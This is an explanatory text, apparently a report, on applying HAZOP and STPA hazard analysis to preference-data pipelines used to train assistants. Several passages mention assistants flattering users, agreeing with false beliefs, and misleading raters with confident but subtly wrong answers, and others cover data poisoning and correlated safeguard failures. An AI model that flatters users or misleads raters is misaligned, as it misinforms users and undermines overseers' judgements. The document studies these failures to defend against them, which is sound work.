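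| Prompts, LESS | Too few users in the prompts are mistaken | The company samples ordinary traffic, in which most users are right | It learns that agreement is good in general | None | Read 500 prompts; fails if fewer than 50 contain a false belief |
| Answer pairs, AS WELL AS | The answers differ in source as well as helpfulness | A large model wrote one answer in most pairs and a small model wrote the other | It picks up the large model's habits, good and bad | None | Test both models for sycophancy; fails if one gives in to mistaken users over twice as often |
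| Answer pairs, PART OF | Raters see answers without their links | The labelling tool shows only plain text | It can cite irrelevant pages without losing reward | Engineers tested the tool, but on answers without links | Compare 20 answers in the tool and the app; fails if anything is missing |
| Raters, OTHER THAN | A chatbot chooses in place of the rater | The company pays by the pair | It takes on the chatbot's leanings | The contract forbids it | Compare raters' agreement with popular chatbots in supervised and unsupervised sessions; fails if it is 10 points higher without supervision |
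| Labelling, NO | The rater has no preference but must choose | The tool has no button for a tie | Its behaviour follows noise, or whatever caught the rater's eye | None | Repeat about 400 pairs; fails if raters change more than 24% of their choices |
| Labelling, AS WELL AS | The label records length as well as helpfulness | The guide does not mention length | It pads its answers, and users miss warnings | Agreement between raters, which a shared bias can raise | Plant 200 pairs that differ only in length; fails if the longer answer wins more than 57% |
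| Pooling, MORE | User votes have more weight than planned | A script reduces the three labels on each pair to one verdict | It leans towards whatever pleases users at once | None | Calculate each source's share of the training data; fails if it differs from the written plan |
| Pooling, REVERSE | The file lists the rejected answer as the winner | The app stores the answer that the user dismissed, while the labelling tool stores the one that the rater chose | It learns the opposite of what users wanted | A script confirms that each record names a valid answer, which is also true of a swapped record | Trace 50 votes from the screen to the file; fails on any mismatch |

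If prompts were missing, labelling would stop until somebody restarted the export, and the model would be no worse. The team therefore closes this row without an action.

Users give 2,000 of the 20,000 labels, or 10%. The script then reduces each set of three raters' labels to a majority verdict, which leaves 6,000 verdicts and 2,000 user votes and raises the users' share to 25%. Analysts could reasonably disagree about whether this is a serious deviation. One might say it is, because the company budgeted for 10% and user votes are the less reliable source. Another might reply that the company never chose 10% as a target. That share follows from hiring three raters per pair, and counting each pair once is at least as natural as counting each label once.

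They agree about the arithmetic, but the design intent doesn't specify whether a "judgement" is a label or a verdict. More evidence about users or raters could inform the choice of a weight but wouldn't show which weight the company intended. The team therefore records the missing decision and assigns it to the product manager, with a deadline before training starts.

### Ranking without failure rates

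An engineer may know how often a type of pump fails, but nobody knows how often a labelling guide omits a necessary rule. The Safety-Critical Systems Club addressed this difficulty in the 2016 edition of its guidance with a Data Integrity Level from 0 to 4, which the Club's 2026 edition calls a data safety assurance level. In the 2016 scheme, a team rates five things as high, medium or low, where high always means that an accident is more likely:

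- proximity, or how directly an error in the data would lead to harm
- dependency, or how heavily the system relies on the data
- detection, or how easily an error could go unnoticed
- prevention, or how hard it is to guard against errors
- correction, or how hard it is to repair or work around them

The team combines these ratings with the severity of the possible harm:

| Severity | Low likelihood | Medium likelihood | High likelihood |
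|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minor: slight injury to one or two people | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Moderate: one serious injury, or several slight ones | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Major: one death, or several serious injuries | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Catastrophic: several deaths | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The Club leaves it to judgement how to merge the five ratings. The household team puts them in order and takes the middle one:

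| Deviation | Severity | Proximity | Dependency | Detection | Prevention | Correction | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few mistaken users | Major | Medium | High | High | Low | Medium | 3 |
| Answers without links | Major | Medium | Medium | High | Low | Medium | 3 |
| Length counts as helpfulness | Moderate | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | 1 |
| Swapped winners and losers | Moderate | Low | Medium | High | Low | Low | 1 |
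| No prompts | Negligible | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |

The first deviation is major because the assistant might confirm a user's false belief that two medicines are safe together. When deviations tie, the team starts with the one that will soon become expensive to repair. If raters have judged thousands of answers without their links, the company must pay for those labels again. Swapped winners and losers can wait longer, because a programmer can swap them back at any time before training.

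The ranking depends mostly on severity. In the Club's scheme, moving from the lowest likelihood to the highest never changes the level by more than one. But if one member of the team thinks a user could die after missing a warning in a padded answer, the length row moves from level 1 to level 3. The team should write down the scenario behind each severity rating so that others can challenge it.

The scale also covers only injuries and environmental damage, while a household assistant is more likely to cost people money or leave them with false beliefs. The Club acknowledges in its 2026 edition that data safety has to consider indirect harm from misinformation. It has always encouraged users to adapt the scheme, and this team would need its own description of a "major" financial loss.

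It also helps to know which direction of error is safer. The Club's 2016 worked example is a system that counts an aircraft's landings to decide when to replace its undercarriage. Wheel sensors can count one bumpy landing several times, while a counter of engine starts misses landings after which the engine kept running. Because too high a count only leads to early replacement, the designers use the highest available count. A team could likewise favor the safer error for some faults in preference data, such as needless caution about medicines, which usually does less harm than false reassurance. Neither direction is safer for errors in agreement, because an assistant can hurt users by contradicting them when they are right about their medicines as well as by agreeing when they are wrong.

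### Turning rows into measurements

A worksheet row makes little difference until the team checks whether the deviation has occurred, which requires a pass mark. Qi and colleagues suggested keeping a model's reliability for critical objects above "X" but did not specify X. Abbaspour and colleagues give stricter example requirements. If an image may show a pedestrian at most 70% hidden, an image at 70.1% fails. The exact figure is more arbitrary for preference data, but the team should still set it before seeing the labels, when nobody yet has a reason to prefer a lenient one.

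**Repeated items.** The number of pairs that raters should see twice depends on how precisely the company wants to know their rate of inconsistency:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / E²

Here p is the expected rate of inconsistency, E is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. For a rate of 20% and a margin of 4 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.0016, or about 384. The company will tolerate a rate of 20%, so the check fails at 24%, because chance alone is unlikely to explain an excess that large.

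The formula assumes that the repeats are independent, but a careless rater will be careless on several of them. If each of the 100 raters repeats four pairs and results from the same rater have a correlation of 0.1, the 400 repeats give as much information as about 308 independent ones, and the margin grows to 4.5 points. If ten raters repeat 40 pairs each, the 400 repeats give only as much information as 82 independent ones, and the margin is nearly 9 points. The company should therefore spread the repeats across all the raters. Four repeats per rater are enough to measure the workforce as a whole but far too few to judge an individual.

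A 20% reversal rate can also have different causes. If raters have a firm preference on every pair but record the wrong answer 11% of the time, about 20% of their choices will change on a second viewing. The rate would also be 20% if they had no preference on 40% of the pairs, guessed on those, and never made a mistake on the rest. A better screen or more time could reduce slips, while a button for ties would give raters an alternative to guessing. If the changes are concentrated on pairs that raters had marked as only "slightly" better, guessing is the more likely explanation.

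**Swapped order.** The company repeats another 400 pairs with the two answers in opposite positions. A rater who picks the same side both times has chosen different answers. Suppose raters change their choice on 90 pairs, picking the left-hand side twice in 60 and the right-hand side twice in 30. Random slips would produce roughly equal numbers, so these raters favor the left-hand side.

To test whether raters favor longer answers, the company plants 200 matched pairs in which one answer is a padded copy of the other. Raters who ignored length would pick the padded copy about half the time or less. The margin of error is about 7 points, so the check fails if raters pick the padded copy more than 57% of the time.

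Agreement needs a different design, because changing an answer from agreement to disagreement also changes its content. The company can keep both answers and change the user's belief instead. One version of a prompt reads "I think these two medicines are safe together" and the other "I think these two medicines are dangerous together". Different raters then compare the same two answers, one correct and one incorrect. Suppose the correct answer wins 90% of the time when the user already believes it and 75% when the user believes the opposite. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the log-odds are 2.20 and 1.10. Changing the user's belief moves the advantage of agreement from one answer to the other, so agreement is worth half the difference, or 0.55 points. Raters prefer the correct answer in both cases, but a reward model trained on their labels would give higher scores for agreement.

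People from outside the workforce, with more time and access to reference books, independently relabel 300 of the pairs. A pattern in their disagreements with the original raters matters more than the number of disagreements. If they reverse 90 labels, and the original raters had chosen the more confident answer in 70 of those, the team has found a bias towards confident answers that it may never have listed. The Club recommends a check by a separate person or system from level 3 upwards, so the company concentrates the relabelling on medical prompts and on answers with links.

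Together these checks add 1,700 labels, about 9%, to the raters' 18,000. Matched pairs are a form of what Abbaspour and colleagues call error guessing, in which experts design tests around failures they already know, such as a vision system that mistakes shadows for obstacles. Relabelling is better at finding new faults because it can reveal a bias that nobody has named, provided that the outsiders don't share it. The 2016 guidance, which lists bias separately from its guidewords, warns that there is no perfect way of checking for it "within the system".

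### Comparing the grid with an outside list

To find what the grid misses, the team needs a list written by someone else. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes 23 problems, ten of which concern human feedback. The paper calls a problem tractable if developers could address it with better methods, and fundamental if overcoming it would take something other than RLHF.

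| Problem | Type | Cells that lead to it | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is hard to select representative raters and get good feedback from them | Tractable | Raters, PART OF | Yes |
| Some raters have harmful biases and opinions | Tractable | Labelling, AS WELL AS | Partial |
| A single rater can poison the data | Tractable | Raters, REVERSE | Yes |
| Raters make simple mistakes through lack of time, attention or care | Tractable | Labelling, MORE, LESS, REVERSE and LATE | Yes |
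| Raters cannot see everything that matters | Tractable | Answer pairs, PART OF | Yes |
| People cannot evaluate difficult tasks well | Fundamental | Raters, NO | Partial |
| Models can mislead raters | Fundamental | Labelling, OTHER THAN | Partial |
| Data collection can introduce biases | Tractable | Prompts, PART OF | Yes |
| Better feedback costs more | Fundamental | None | No |
| Richer kinds of feedback take more effort | Fundamental | None | No |

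The grid leads fairly directly to five of the ten problems. One is that raters cannot see everything that matters. In a case cited by Casper and colleagues, people trained a robotic hand by judging flat images of it. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object instead of towards the object, because the two looked alike on screen. A team that applied PART OF to what raters see would have a fair chance of anticipating this.

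The partial matches miss the hardest part of each problem. Applying NO to the raters might lead the company to hire a pharmacist for questions about medicines, but that doesn't help when nobody can judge the answer well. Casper and colleagues mention a study in which people with unlimited time to check a model's summaries still missed over half of the critical errors. Similarly, applying OTHER THAN identifies raters who mistake a confident tone for accuracy, but not the later stage at which training rewards the assistant for misleading them.

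No cell leads the team to the two trade-offs. Every step could go as intended, with the budget spent exactly as planned, and the company could still be unable to afford labels on long conversations. The kind of feedback can also cause problems when every step goes as intended. Casper and colleagues give an example in which answers of type A are always worth 1 to the rater, while the rater values type B at 10 in 40% of cases and overlooks its merits in the other 60%. The rater prefers A in 60% of comparisons, although B is worth 4 on average, and every label faithfully records the rater's preference. The cell for LESS and pooling would come closest, since the team noticed there that the file omits the strength of preferences, but they noticed only because this company had collected it.

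All five direct matches are tractable problems, and none of the four fundamental problems has a full match. This is roughly what one would expect from a method for finding departures from a design, since a fundamental problem can remain even when everyone follows the design perfectly. But Casper and colleagues describe the distinction between tractable and fundamental problems as soft, so the pattern deserves only modest weight.

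Most cells in the grid match none of the ten problems. Many of those cells are minor, but the one for swapped winners and losers is not, and the ten problems include no software or storage faults. The other 13 problems concern the reward model and the finished assistant, and most fall outside the six nodes. One exception is the problem that a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society, which the team would encounter when it found that nobody had chosen a voting rule.

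Five direct matches out of ten still overstate how well the method works, because the list was public long before anyone filled in the grid. Anyone who already knows that raters can poison data will see it at once in "Raters, REVERSE". The cells are also very broad. "Labelling, AS WELL AS" would match any influence on a rater, such as the length of an answer. An analyst can always find a matching cell after a problem is discovered, but that doesn't show that a team would have thought of the problem beforehand.

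The choice of guidewords has a similar effect. This team left out EARLY, so nothing in its grid points directly to users voting before they have tried the advice. A generous marker could still award a match under LATE, because the result of the advice arrives after the vote. A fairer test would use faults the team could not have known about, such as ones secretly planted in the pipeline by an outsider, and compare the results with those of a team working without guidewords.

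### When to repeat the analysis

The analysis describes the pipeline as it was on one date. One of the principles in the Club's 2026 guidance is that data must continue to meet its safety principles through "all changes, reuse, re-deployment and re-purposing". Taken literally, this could mean a new HAZOP for every batch of labels. Abbaspour and colleagues even cite the maxim that changing anything changes everything. But the 2016 guidance accepts that people change data too often to revisit the whole safety argument each time. The household team therefore decides in advance which changes will reopen which cells:

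| Change | Cells to repeat |
|---|---|
| The company adds a new source of feedback | Every node except instructions (40 cells) |
| The guide changes | Instructions, labelling and pooling (24) |
| A different model writes the answers | Answer pairs and labelling (16) |
| A new vendor supplies raters | Raters and labelling (16) |
| The company reuses the dataset for another assistant | All 48 |
| Someone finds a fault that no row describes | The node where it arose, and the same guideword at every other node (13) |

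A new source of feedback reopens so many cells because it can change the meaning of a label. Suppose the company adds thumbs-up clicks after launch, as OpenAI did before the GPT-4o update that it had to withdraw. A click rates one answer instead of comparing two, so the intent for labelling no longer fits. Users choose when to click, which affects both the prompts and the mix of people in the data. The product manager must also reconsider how much weight users should have. The 2016 guidance warns that combining data from several sources can lower the quality of the whole to that of the weakest, so checks that the raters' labels passed would not cover the new mixture.

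Reuse is easier to overlook because the data stays the same. If the company later builds an assistant for pharmacists, the labels will still record what helped householders, who may have preferred a simple answer to one with exact doses. Even if the old dataset passed every check again, the team would have to rewrite the intents before it could tell whether the labels suit pharmacists.

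## Faults that arise between steps, and the system-theoretic alternative

The household team examined its pipeline one cell at a time, but some faults may not belong to any single cell. The objection can be set out in three steps:

1. A HAZOP team applies each guideword to one property of one node at a time.
2. Some hazards arise while every node does what its designers intended, or only when several nodes combine.
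3. So a team could fill in every cell correctly and still miss those hazards.

Engineers have many examples of the second premise. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook on system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), describe how an anti-theft device brought a ferry system in Washington state to a standstill. A rental company had fitted its cars with a device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The ferries' motion triggered the devices, and nobody could clear the decks until enough tow trucks arrived. Both the ferries and the devices had worked as intended.

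Leveson and Thomas argue that engineers can study parts separately only if the parts work independently, behave the same alone as together and form no feedback loops. Analysts must also be able to examine the interactions two at a time. Leveson and Thomas count HAZOP among the methods that rely on these assumptions, because a HAZOP team follows a chain of events starting from a deviation.

The first premise is true but incomplete, because a HAZOP team starts from one node but follows causes and consequences beyond it. In the household worksheet, for example, the way the company sampled its prompts affected the trained model. The worksheet is less suited to a consequence that later feeds back as a cause, or to two conditions that cause harm only in combination.

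### Training changes what raters judge

Suppose the household company collects a new batch of labels on the trained assistant's answers and trains it again. In the first round, 15% of answers contained an obvious mistake and 5% a subtle one. Raters noticed all of the obvious mistakes and none of the subtle ones, so they caught three quarters of the total. (These figures are invented.)

The reward model learns to mark down obvious mistakes, and training cuts them to 1% of answers, while subtle ones stay at 5%. The share of answers with a mistake falls from 20% to 6%, but raters now catch only one mistake in six. Further rounds can do little about the rest, because the labels contain no information about mistakes nobody noticed. If subtle mistakes tend to come with something raters like, such as a confident tone, training could make them more common.

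Nobody has changed the raters, the guide or the software. If the company had required raters to catch at least 70% of mistakes, they would have passed in the first round and failed in the second. The grid has a place for this deviation, since the intent for the raters node is that they can judge which answer would help more. But an analysis done before the first round would have been too early. The household team's plan for repeating the analysis only partly solves this, because when a different model writes the answers, the team reopens the cells for answer pairs and labelling but not those for raters.

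### Combinations of data and of safeguards

Batches of data can also interact. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that the same training examples can have almost no effect in one dataset but cause a hidden fault in another. This limits what auditing data in isolation can reveal. A HAZOP team would therefore have to consider the combined dataset as well as each batch.

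Safeguards can fail in combination too. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) illustrate this with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they always coincide.

They then checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could make a technique fail. RLHF, training on AI feedback, and weak-to-strong generalisation (in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model) were all vulnerable to the same five. One of these conditions is that judging an answer may be nearly as hard as producing it, so a company that replaced its raters with an AI judge would keep this weakness.

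Besides human raters, Dung and Mai blame the training process that the three techniques share and the common assumption that judging work is easier than doing it. Their ratings are theoretical judgements rather than experimental results, and they call the analysis exploratory.

The same arithmetic applies to checks on preference data. Suppose the household company has three ways to detect a bias towards length: agreement between raters, the reward model's accuracy on new labels, and a trial with users. Each misses the bias 20% of the time. If the misses are independent, all three miss it in 0.8% of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But suppose that in 15% of cases raters and users both prefer long answers, which makes all three checks miss the bias. Each check still misses it 20% of the time overall, but all three now miss it together about 15% of the time, so the two extra checks reduce the risk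 only from 20% to about 15%.

OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update with users was a weak safeguard for the same reason. A HAZOP team could list three safeguards in its worksheet without noticing that all three depend on the same people's taste. Dung and Mai argue that a technique with different weaknesses can deserve priority over a more reliable one that shares the weaknesses of the rest. For the household company, this is a reason to prioritise the planted pairs that differ only in length, since they can reveal the bias even if every rater has it.

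### How STPA works

STPA treats accidents as failures of control. Leveson and Thomas illustrate this with a flight simulator at the University of Graz, whose rudder pedals often broke although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. The simulator did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft comes to a stop, and without that cue, pilots braked longer and harder than they needed to. An engineer who looked only at the pedals might have fitted stronger ones, but the better remedy was to change the software so that pilots felt the dip.

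An analyst works through four steps, which could look like this for the household company:

| Step | What the analyst does | Household example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Lists the losses that people want to avoid, and the hazards that could lead to them | Loss: a user is injured after following bad advice. Hazard: the training data favours misleading answers over accurate ones |
| Control structure | Draws who or what controls each process, and what feedback comes back | The data manager releases labels for reward-model training and receives check results, test scores and complaints |
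| Unsafe control actions | Finds the conditions in which an action, or a failure to act, leads to a hazard | The manager releases a biased batch |
| Loss scenarios | Explains why that could happen | The checks measure agreement, which a shared bias can raise |

A controller can be a person, a team or a program. Each has a "process model", a representation of whatever it controls, and many accidents begin when that model is wrong. In the repeated training above, the manager may still believe that raters catch most mistakes, because this was true in the first round and no feedback has corrected the belief since.

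### Releasing a batch of labels

Leveson and Thomas list four ways an action can be unsafe. The table applies them to the data manager's decision to release labels for reward-model training, using invented scenarios.

| Type | Unsafe action | How it could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Not done | The manager withholds a corrective batch while the training data favours agreement with mistaken users | New raters disagree with the old ones, and the manager takes this as a sign of careless work |
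| Done when unsafe | The manager releases a batch for which raters saw answers without their links | The check report covers missing records, but not what appeared on the raters' screens |
| Wrong time or order | The manager releases a batch before outsiders have relabelled its medical pairs | Training has a fixed start date, and the relabelling results go to another team |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The manager keeps a nightly feed of user votes open after the votes have begun to reward flattery | Approval is rising, and the manager believes that the assistant is improving |

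The fourth type applies only to actions that last for some time. A single release has no duration, so the example uses a continuous feed. The manager could also stop the feed too soon, for instance after a week when only enthusiasts had voted. An analyst could instead treat opening and closing the feed as separate actions. The same faults would then count as timing faults, because the manager would be closing the feed too late or too early.

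The description of each unsafe action must include the actual conditions that make it unsafe. "The manager releases a batch believing it to be sound" doesn't meet this requirement, because the belief is a possible cause and belongs in the last column. Once the conditions are clear, the analyst can turn the action into a rule, such as "the manager must not release medical pairs before outsiders have relabelled them". The analyst can then use the scenario to identify what would make the rule workable, which here is that someone sends the relabelling results to the manager.

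Leveson and Thomas also insist that analysts keep an unsafe action on the list even when a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may not work in the worst case. A HAZOP team often closes a row if the safeguards look good enough. The stricter rule is useful where several safeguards could fail together, but it makes the list longer.

### STPA applied to AI development

Researchers have only recently begun to apply STPA to the most advanced AI systems, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). The work closest to preference data is Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, who adapted the method into a guideline called Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE). They developed it on three cases:

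- a linear-regression model from the Netherlands that predicts sepsis in premature babies
- a reinforcement-learning program, under development in Canada, that sets insulin doses without a person's approval
- text-to-image models that artists use for storyboards

The first step needed the most rethinking. Rismani and colleagues added the loss of things such as privacy and creativity to the usual injuries and damage. They also drew the system's boundary around the processes of developing and using a model rather than the model itself, because developers can choose the data but have little control over what the model learns from it.

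The control diagrams had to allow for changing roles, because the sepsis alarm only informs doctors if they may ignore it but controls them if the hospital requires them to act on it. Finding unsafe actions took little adaptation, but the last step needed a new class of scenario, in which retraining, updates or wider use outpace the existing safeguards. These scenarios are the nearest published support for the worry about repeated training rounds, though they come from the analysts' reasoning about their cases, not from measurements.

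Several of the hazards concern datasets. The sepsis data could be mislabelled, unbalanced or too small, or could breach privacy rules. It could also include clinical information that exists only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. A model trained on such information might score well by detecting the doctor's suspicion, although it is meant to give a warning before anyone suspects sepsis. Similarly, a bias shared by raters can go unnoticed when a model predicts their preferences accurately.

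For the image data, the hazards were poorly matched text and images, harmful content and a lack of diversity. Rismani and colleagues found 22 unsafe actions that could lead to these hazards, and many involved two teams that failed to coordinate. In one scenario, a team responsible for ethical requirements has too many reviews to finish on time, so the product team goes ahead with outdated filters. The household grid has a cell for a late guide (Instructions, LATE), but a HAZOP team might not look for a cause in another department's workload.

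PHASE is less specific than the household grid about why a label might be wrong. It treats "mislabelled" as a single hazard, while the grid separates slips, guesses, a liking for length and several other reasons. None of the three cases involved preference labels, and the results were not compared with a HAZOP. The lead author did the analyses, taking 10 to 12 hours for each part of the image case, and checked the hazards against the literature and with experts. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the analyst's values and assumptions, and that a diagram of control and feedback captures collaboration and social influence poorly.

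Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapted the method differently in *RL-STPA*. A neural network that flies a drone has no separate navigation and landing parts for an analyst to diagram, so they divided the mission into phases, tested each phase under disturbances, and proposed using the failures to revise the training. Their evidence comes from one simulated drone, with 20 runs per condition. The drone got past a tree every time in still air, but 55% of the time in a 9-metre-per-second wind and 40% at twice that speed. With so few runs, the difference between 55% and 40% could easily be due to chance, but the drop from 100% is too large for that.

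Despite its perfect success rate, the drone came closer to the tree than the safety limit of 0.25 metres, even in still air. Senczyszyn and colleagues then added training in wind and a penalty for flying too close, but do not report whether these changes helped. They also say the method cannot guarantee finding every way the drone might fail. Testing again after each round of training would suit preference data, but this experiment provides no evidence about raters.

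### Nodes larger than a step

HAZOP practitioners can answer much of the objection by choosing different nodes. A node does not have to be a piece of equipment. The international standard, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)*, includes worked examples on emergency planning and on a procedure for sounding train horns in a yard. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, describes "global nodes" that cover a whole process, which teams use for events that affect several nodes at once, such as floods and power cuts. Primatech also warns that teams can miss scenarios by focusing on individual nodes.

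The household team could make "the next training round" a node, with the intent that raters catch at least as large a share of mistakes as before. Applying the guideword LESS would then identify the fall in that share from three quarters to one sixth. To measure the share, the company could plant answers with known mistakes, including subtle ones, in every round. The team could also treat the safeguards together as a node, with the intent that every serious fault has at least one check that doesn't depend on the raters' judgement. Applying NO gives a serious fault that only the raters could reveal. With eight guidewords, the two new nodes would add 16 cells to the original 48.

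STPA's four types of unsafe action closely resemble guidewords. "Not done" matches NO, and the timing errors match EARLY, LATE, BEFORE and AFTER. Under "done when unsafe", Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to consider whether an action is too strong, too weak or in the wrong direction, which corresponds to MORE, LESS and REVERSE. They consider the four types provably complete, which may be true, but the analyst still has to think of the conditions in which an action would be unsafe. For example, the manager can't learn that the raters saw no links just from knowing that a release can be "done when unsafe".

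An STPA diagram can have gaps too. The one Rismani and colleagues drew for the sepsis data left out the clinicians. They still listed a failure to consult physicians among the scenarios, presumably because the analyst knew the project well enough to think of it. An STPA analyst who forgot to draw the link from the trained assistant back to the raters could miss the problem with repeated rounds, just as a HAZOP team could if it left out the node.

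Leveson and Thomas report that, in many comparisons, STPA found every scenario that HAZOP and other traditional methods found, and many more, at lower cost. They developed the method themselves and refer readers to workshop presentations for details, which weakens the case for preferring STPA. The results also might not carry over from aircraft and vehicles to preference labels, whose faults are often in people's judgement.

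Even so, the methods differ in more than vocabulary. Suppose the company decides that user votes should make up half of the training data, and the pipeline delivers exactly half. A HAZOP team applying the guidewords to the pooling node would find no deviation in the share of votes. An STPA analyst starts from the losses and has to consider when releasing those votes would be dangerous even if everyone follows the plan, such as when users reward flattery. Leveson and Thomas warn analysts not to assume that the specified functions are safe. A HAZOP team may challenge an intent, but the method does not require it to.

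STPA also requires the analyst to identify who makes each decision and what that person knows at the time. The household team assigned the choice of voting weight to the product manager, but did not record how the manager would later learn that the choice was bad. Guidewords, however, help a team examine the label more closely. Applying AS WELL AS to labelling prompts the team to list what a choice might reflect besides helpfulness, while STPA's "done when unsafe" covers all of these possibilities without suggesting any.

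A company could reasonably use STPA for decisions that connect the steps, such as releasing a batch or starting another round, and HAZOP for the instructions, the labels and the pooling. Nobody appears to have tried this combination on preference data. An easy first step would be to list the people whose judgement each safeguard depends on. If every safeguard depends on the same hundred raters, the company needs a different kind of check more than another analysis.

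## How complete and repeatable structured hazard searches are

A company choosing between HAZOP and STPA would want to know what share of the hazards each method finds, and whether a second team would find the same ones. Hospital researchers have had similar teams analyse the same process, then compared the hazards each team listed. Older studies of chemical plants compare a team's list with later analyses or real accidents. None of these studies concerns preference data, so their results apply to it only partly.

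### Two teams, two lists

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared FMEAs by two teams from the same English hospital trust. Both FMEAs covered how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. The teams divided the process into much the same steps and each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. Their severity and priority scores also differed markedly.

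Some of the difference in priorities may come from multiplying the scores. Severity, probability and detectability scores of 3, 8 and 8 give a product of 192, and so do scores of 8, 3 and 8. Raising the severity by one point in each case changes the products to 256 and 216, so a one-point disagreement can reorder the list. Shebl and colleagues consider the multiplication invalid because the steps on such scales are not equal in size.

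Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, ran an experiment at a London service that monitors patients on warfarin. Five people used SWIFT, the structured "what if" technique, and five others used a healthcare version of FMEA (HFMEA). Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, and both worked with the same facilitators and the same diagram of the clinic's tasks.

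| | SWIFT group | HFMEA group |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Risks listed | 61 | 72 |
| Full match in the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partial match | 11 | 14 |
| No match | 33 | 42 |

The groups also disagreed about the worst risks. The HFMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to analyse further, and none of the 12 fully matched a risk in the SWIFT list. The groups differed in method, membership and time, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered most. But the antibiotics teams used the same method and still produced very different lists.

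Matching two lists also takes judgement. When two of the researchers compared the warfarin lists independently, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.48). They then added a category for partial matches, such as "unaware of patient transport needs" and a failure to identify special requirements.

### Estimating what both teams missed

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Potts and colleagues applied this method, called capture-recapture, to risks. In its simplest form, the formula is

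estimated total = (length of list 1 × length of list 2) / number on both lists

If a partial match counts as half, the warfarin lists have about 23 risks in common. A version of the formula that corrects for small samples gives a total of 190 risks. The two groups had listed about 110 different risks between them, so both would have missed about 80. For the antibiotics teams, the simple formula gives a total of about 147 failures, of which they had found 83.

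These totals are rough, because the formula assumes that the searches are independent and that every risk is equally easy to find. Suppose a preference-data pipeline has 20 obvious faults, which each team finds 90% of the time, and 80 subtle ones, which each team finds 10% of the time. On average, each team lists 26 faults, and 17 are on both lists. Together the teams have found 35 of the 100 faults, but the formula estimates a total of about 40, so they would believe they had missed only about five. The estimate can also be too high, for instance if the teams describe the same fault in different words and nobody notices.

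A developer could still use the method with little effort by having two teams search separately. If their lists barely overlap, many faults probably remain unfound. A large overlap is less informative, since both teams may have listed only the well-known faults, such as sycophancy and a preference for longer responses.

### Comparing the lists with real failures

Because two teams can agree and still miss what goes wrong in practice, Shebl and colleagues compared the FMEAs with three years of incident reports. Of the 22 relevant incidents, 13 (59%) were of types that the teams had listed. This is only a rough measure, because staff don't report every incident. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. Neither team had listed omitted doses, although applying the guideword NO to the dose would have suggested them.

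The warfarin groups also missed problems the service already knew about. Earlier investigations had identified poor communication with other services, particularly family doctors, as a key problem, but it was largely absent from both lists because the task diagram covered only what the service controlled. The HFMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but "parked" the subject because it did not fit the structure, and it never reached the final list. Neither group mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles. Nine of the ten participants still thought their workshop had identified the most serious hazards.

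In *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, Suokas and Pyy (1988) collected 69 descriptions of accidents and disturbances, 51 of them from seven Finnish process plants. They judged which contributing factors HAZOP, FMEA and two other methods would have identified. The overall figure for the four methods was 55%, with 66% for physical factors, 49% for human factors, and 33% for management and information factors. Nobody ran the analyses before the accidents, so these percentages depend on the evaluators' guesses about what a team would have noticed.

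*Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) follows a real HAZOP at a Danish chemical plant through to the plant's first runs. The HAZOP led to 12 changes, about half of which the engineers would have made later anyway. A separate analysis of possible operator errors led to 23 changes. In principle the HAZOP covered every disturbance, but the team did it before the operating procedures were available, so they overlooked faults that arise between one operating step and the next.

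The most serious oversight was discovered only as the plant was about to start. A single electronic failure could have opened the valve at the bottom of the distillation kettle and released boiling methanol. The team had noticed the general problem months earlier, but the action sheet was ambiguous and the engineers had solved only part of the problem. A study that counted the hazards on the worksheet would have counted this one as found.

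### What carries over to preference data

Taylor and colleagues thought a complete search was possible within limits, because a limited set of variables, such as temperature and pressure, describes the state of a plant. The same is true of some parts of a preference-data pipeline, where a developer can list and check every point at which software copies or converts a label. But nobody can list every property of an answer that might sway a rater. The figures from Suokas and Pyy are another reason for caution, because most labelling faults concern people and information, the areas where the two expected the methods to do worst.

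Hospitals and industrial plants keep records of what went wrong. For example, an omitted dose leaves a gap in a patient's chart. A fault in preference data is much harder to trace back to its cause, so a developer may never learn that the team overlooked it, which would leave the next team with no better list of hazards to work from.

A researcher can safely test a hazard search method on preference data by copying a dataset, reversing some of the labels and checking who notices. A comparable test at a chemical plant would be too dangerous, since it could mean releasing boiling methanol to find out whether a HAZOP team had foreseen it.

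### How a list can narrow a search

A checklist helps a team find the hazards it lists but can draw attention away from others. The team at the Danish plant recognised that the condenser could freeze and block but thought this a minor problem, and the blockages proved more frequent than expected. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the team's work on another cause of blockage had distracted it from this one. They also found that their checklist, organised around vessels, tended to hide problems with heat exchangers. A labelling team whose checklist mentions length, tone and agreement might similarly stop looking once it has checked those three.

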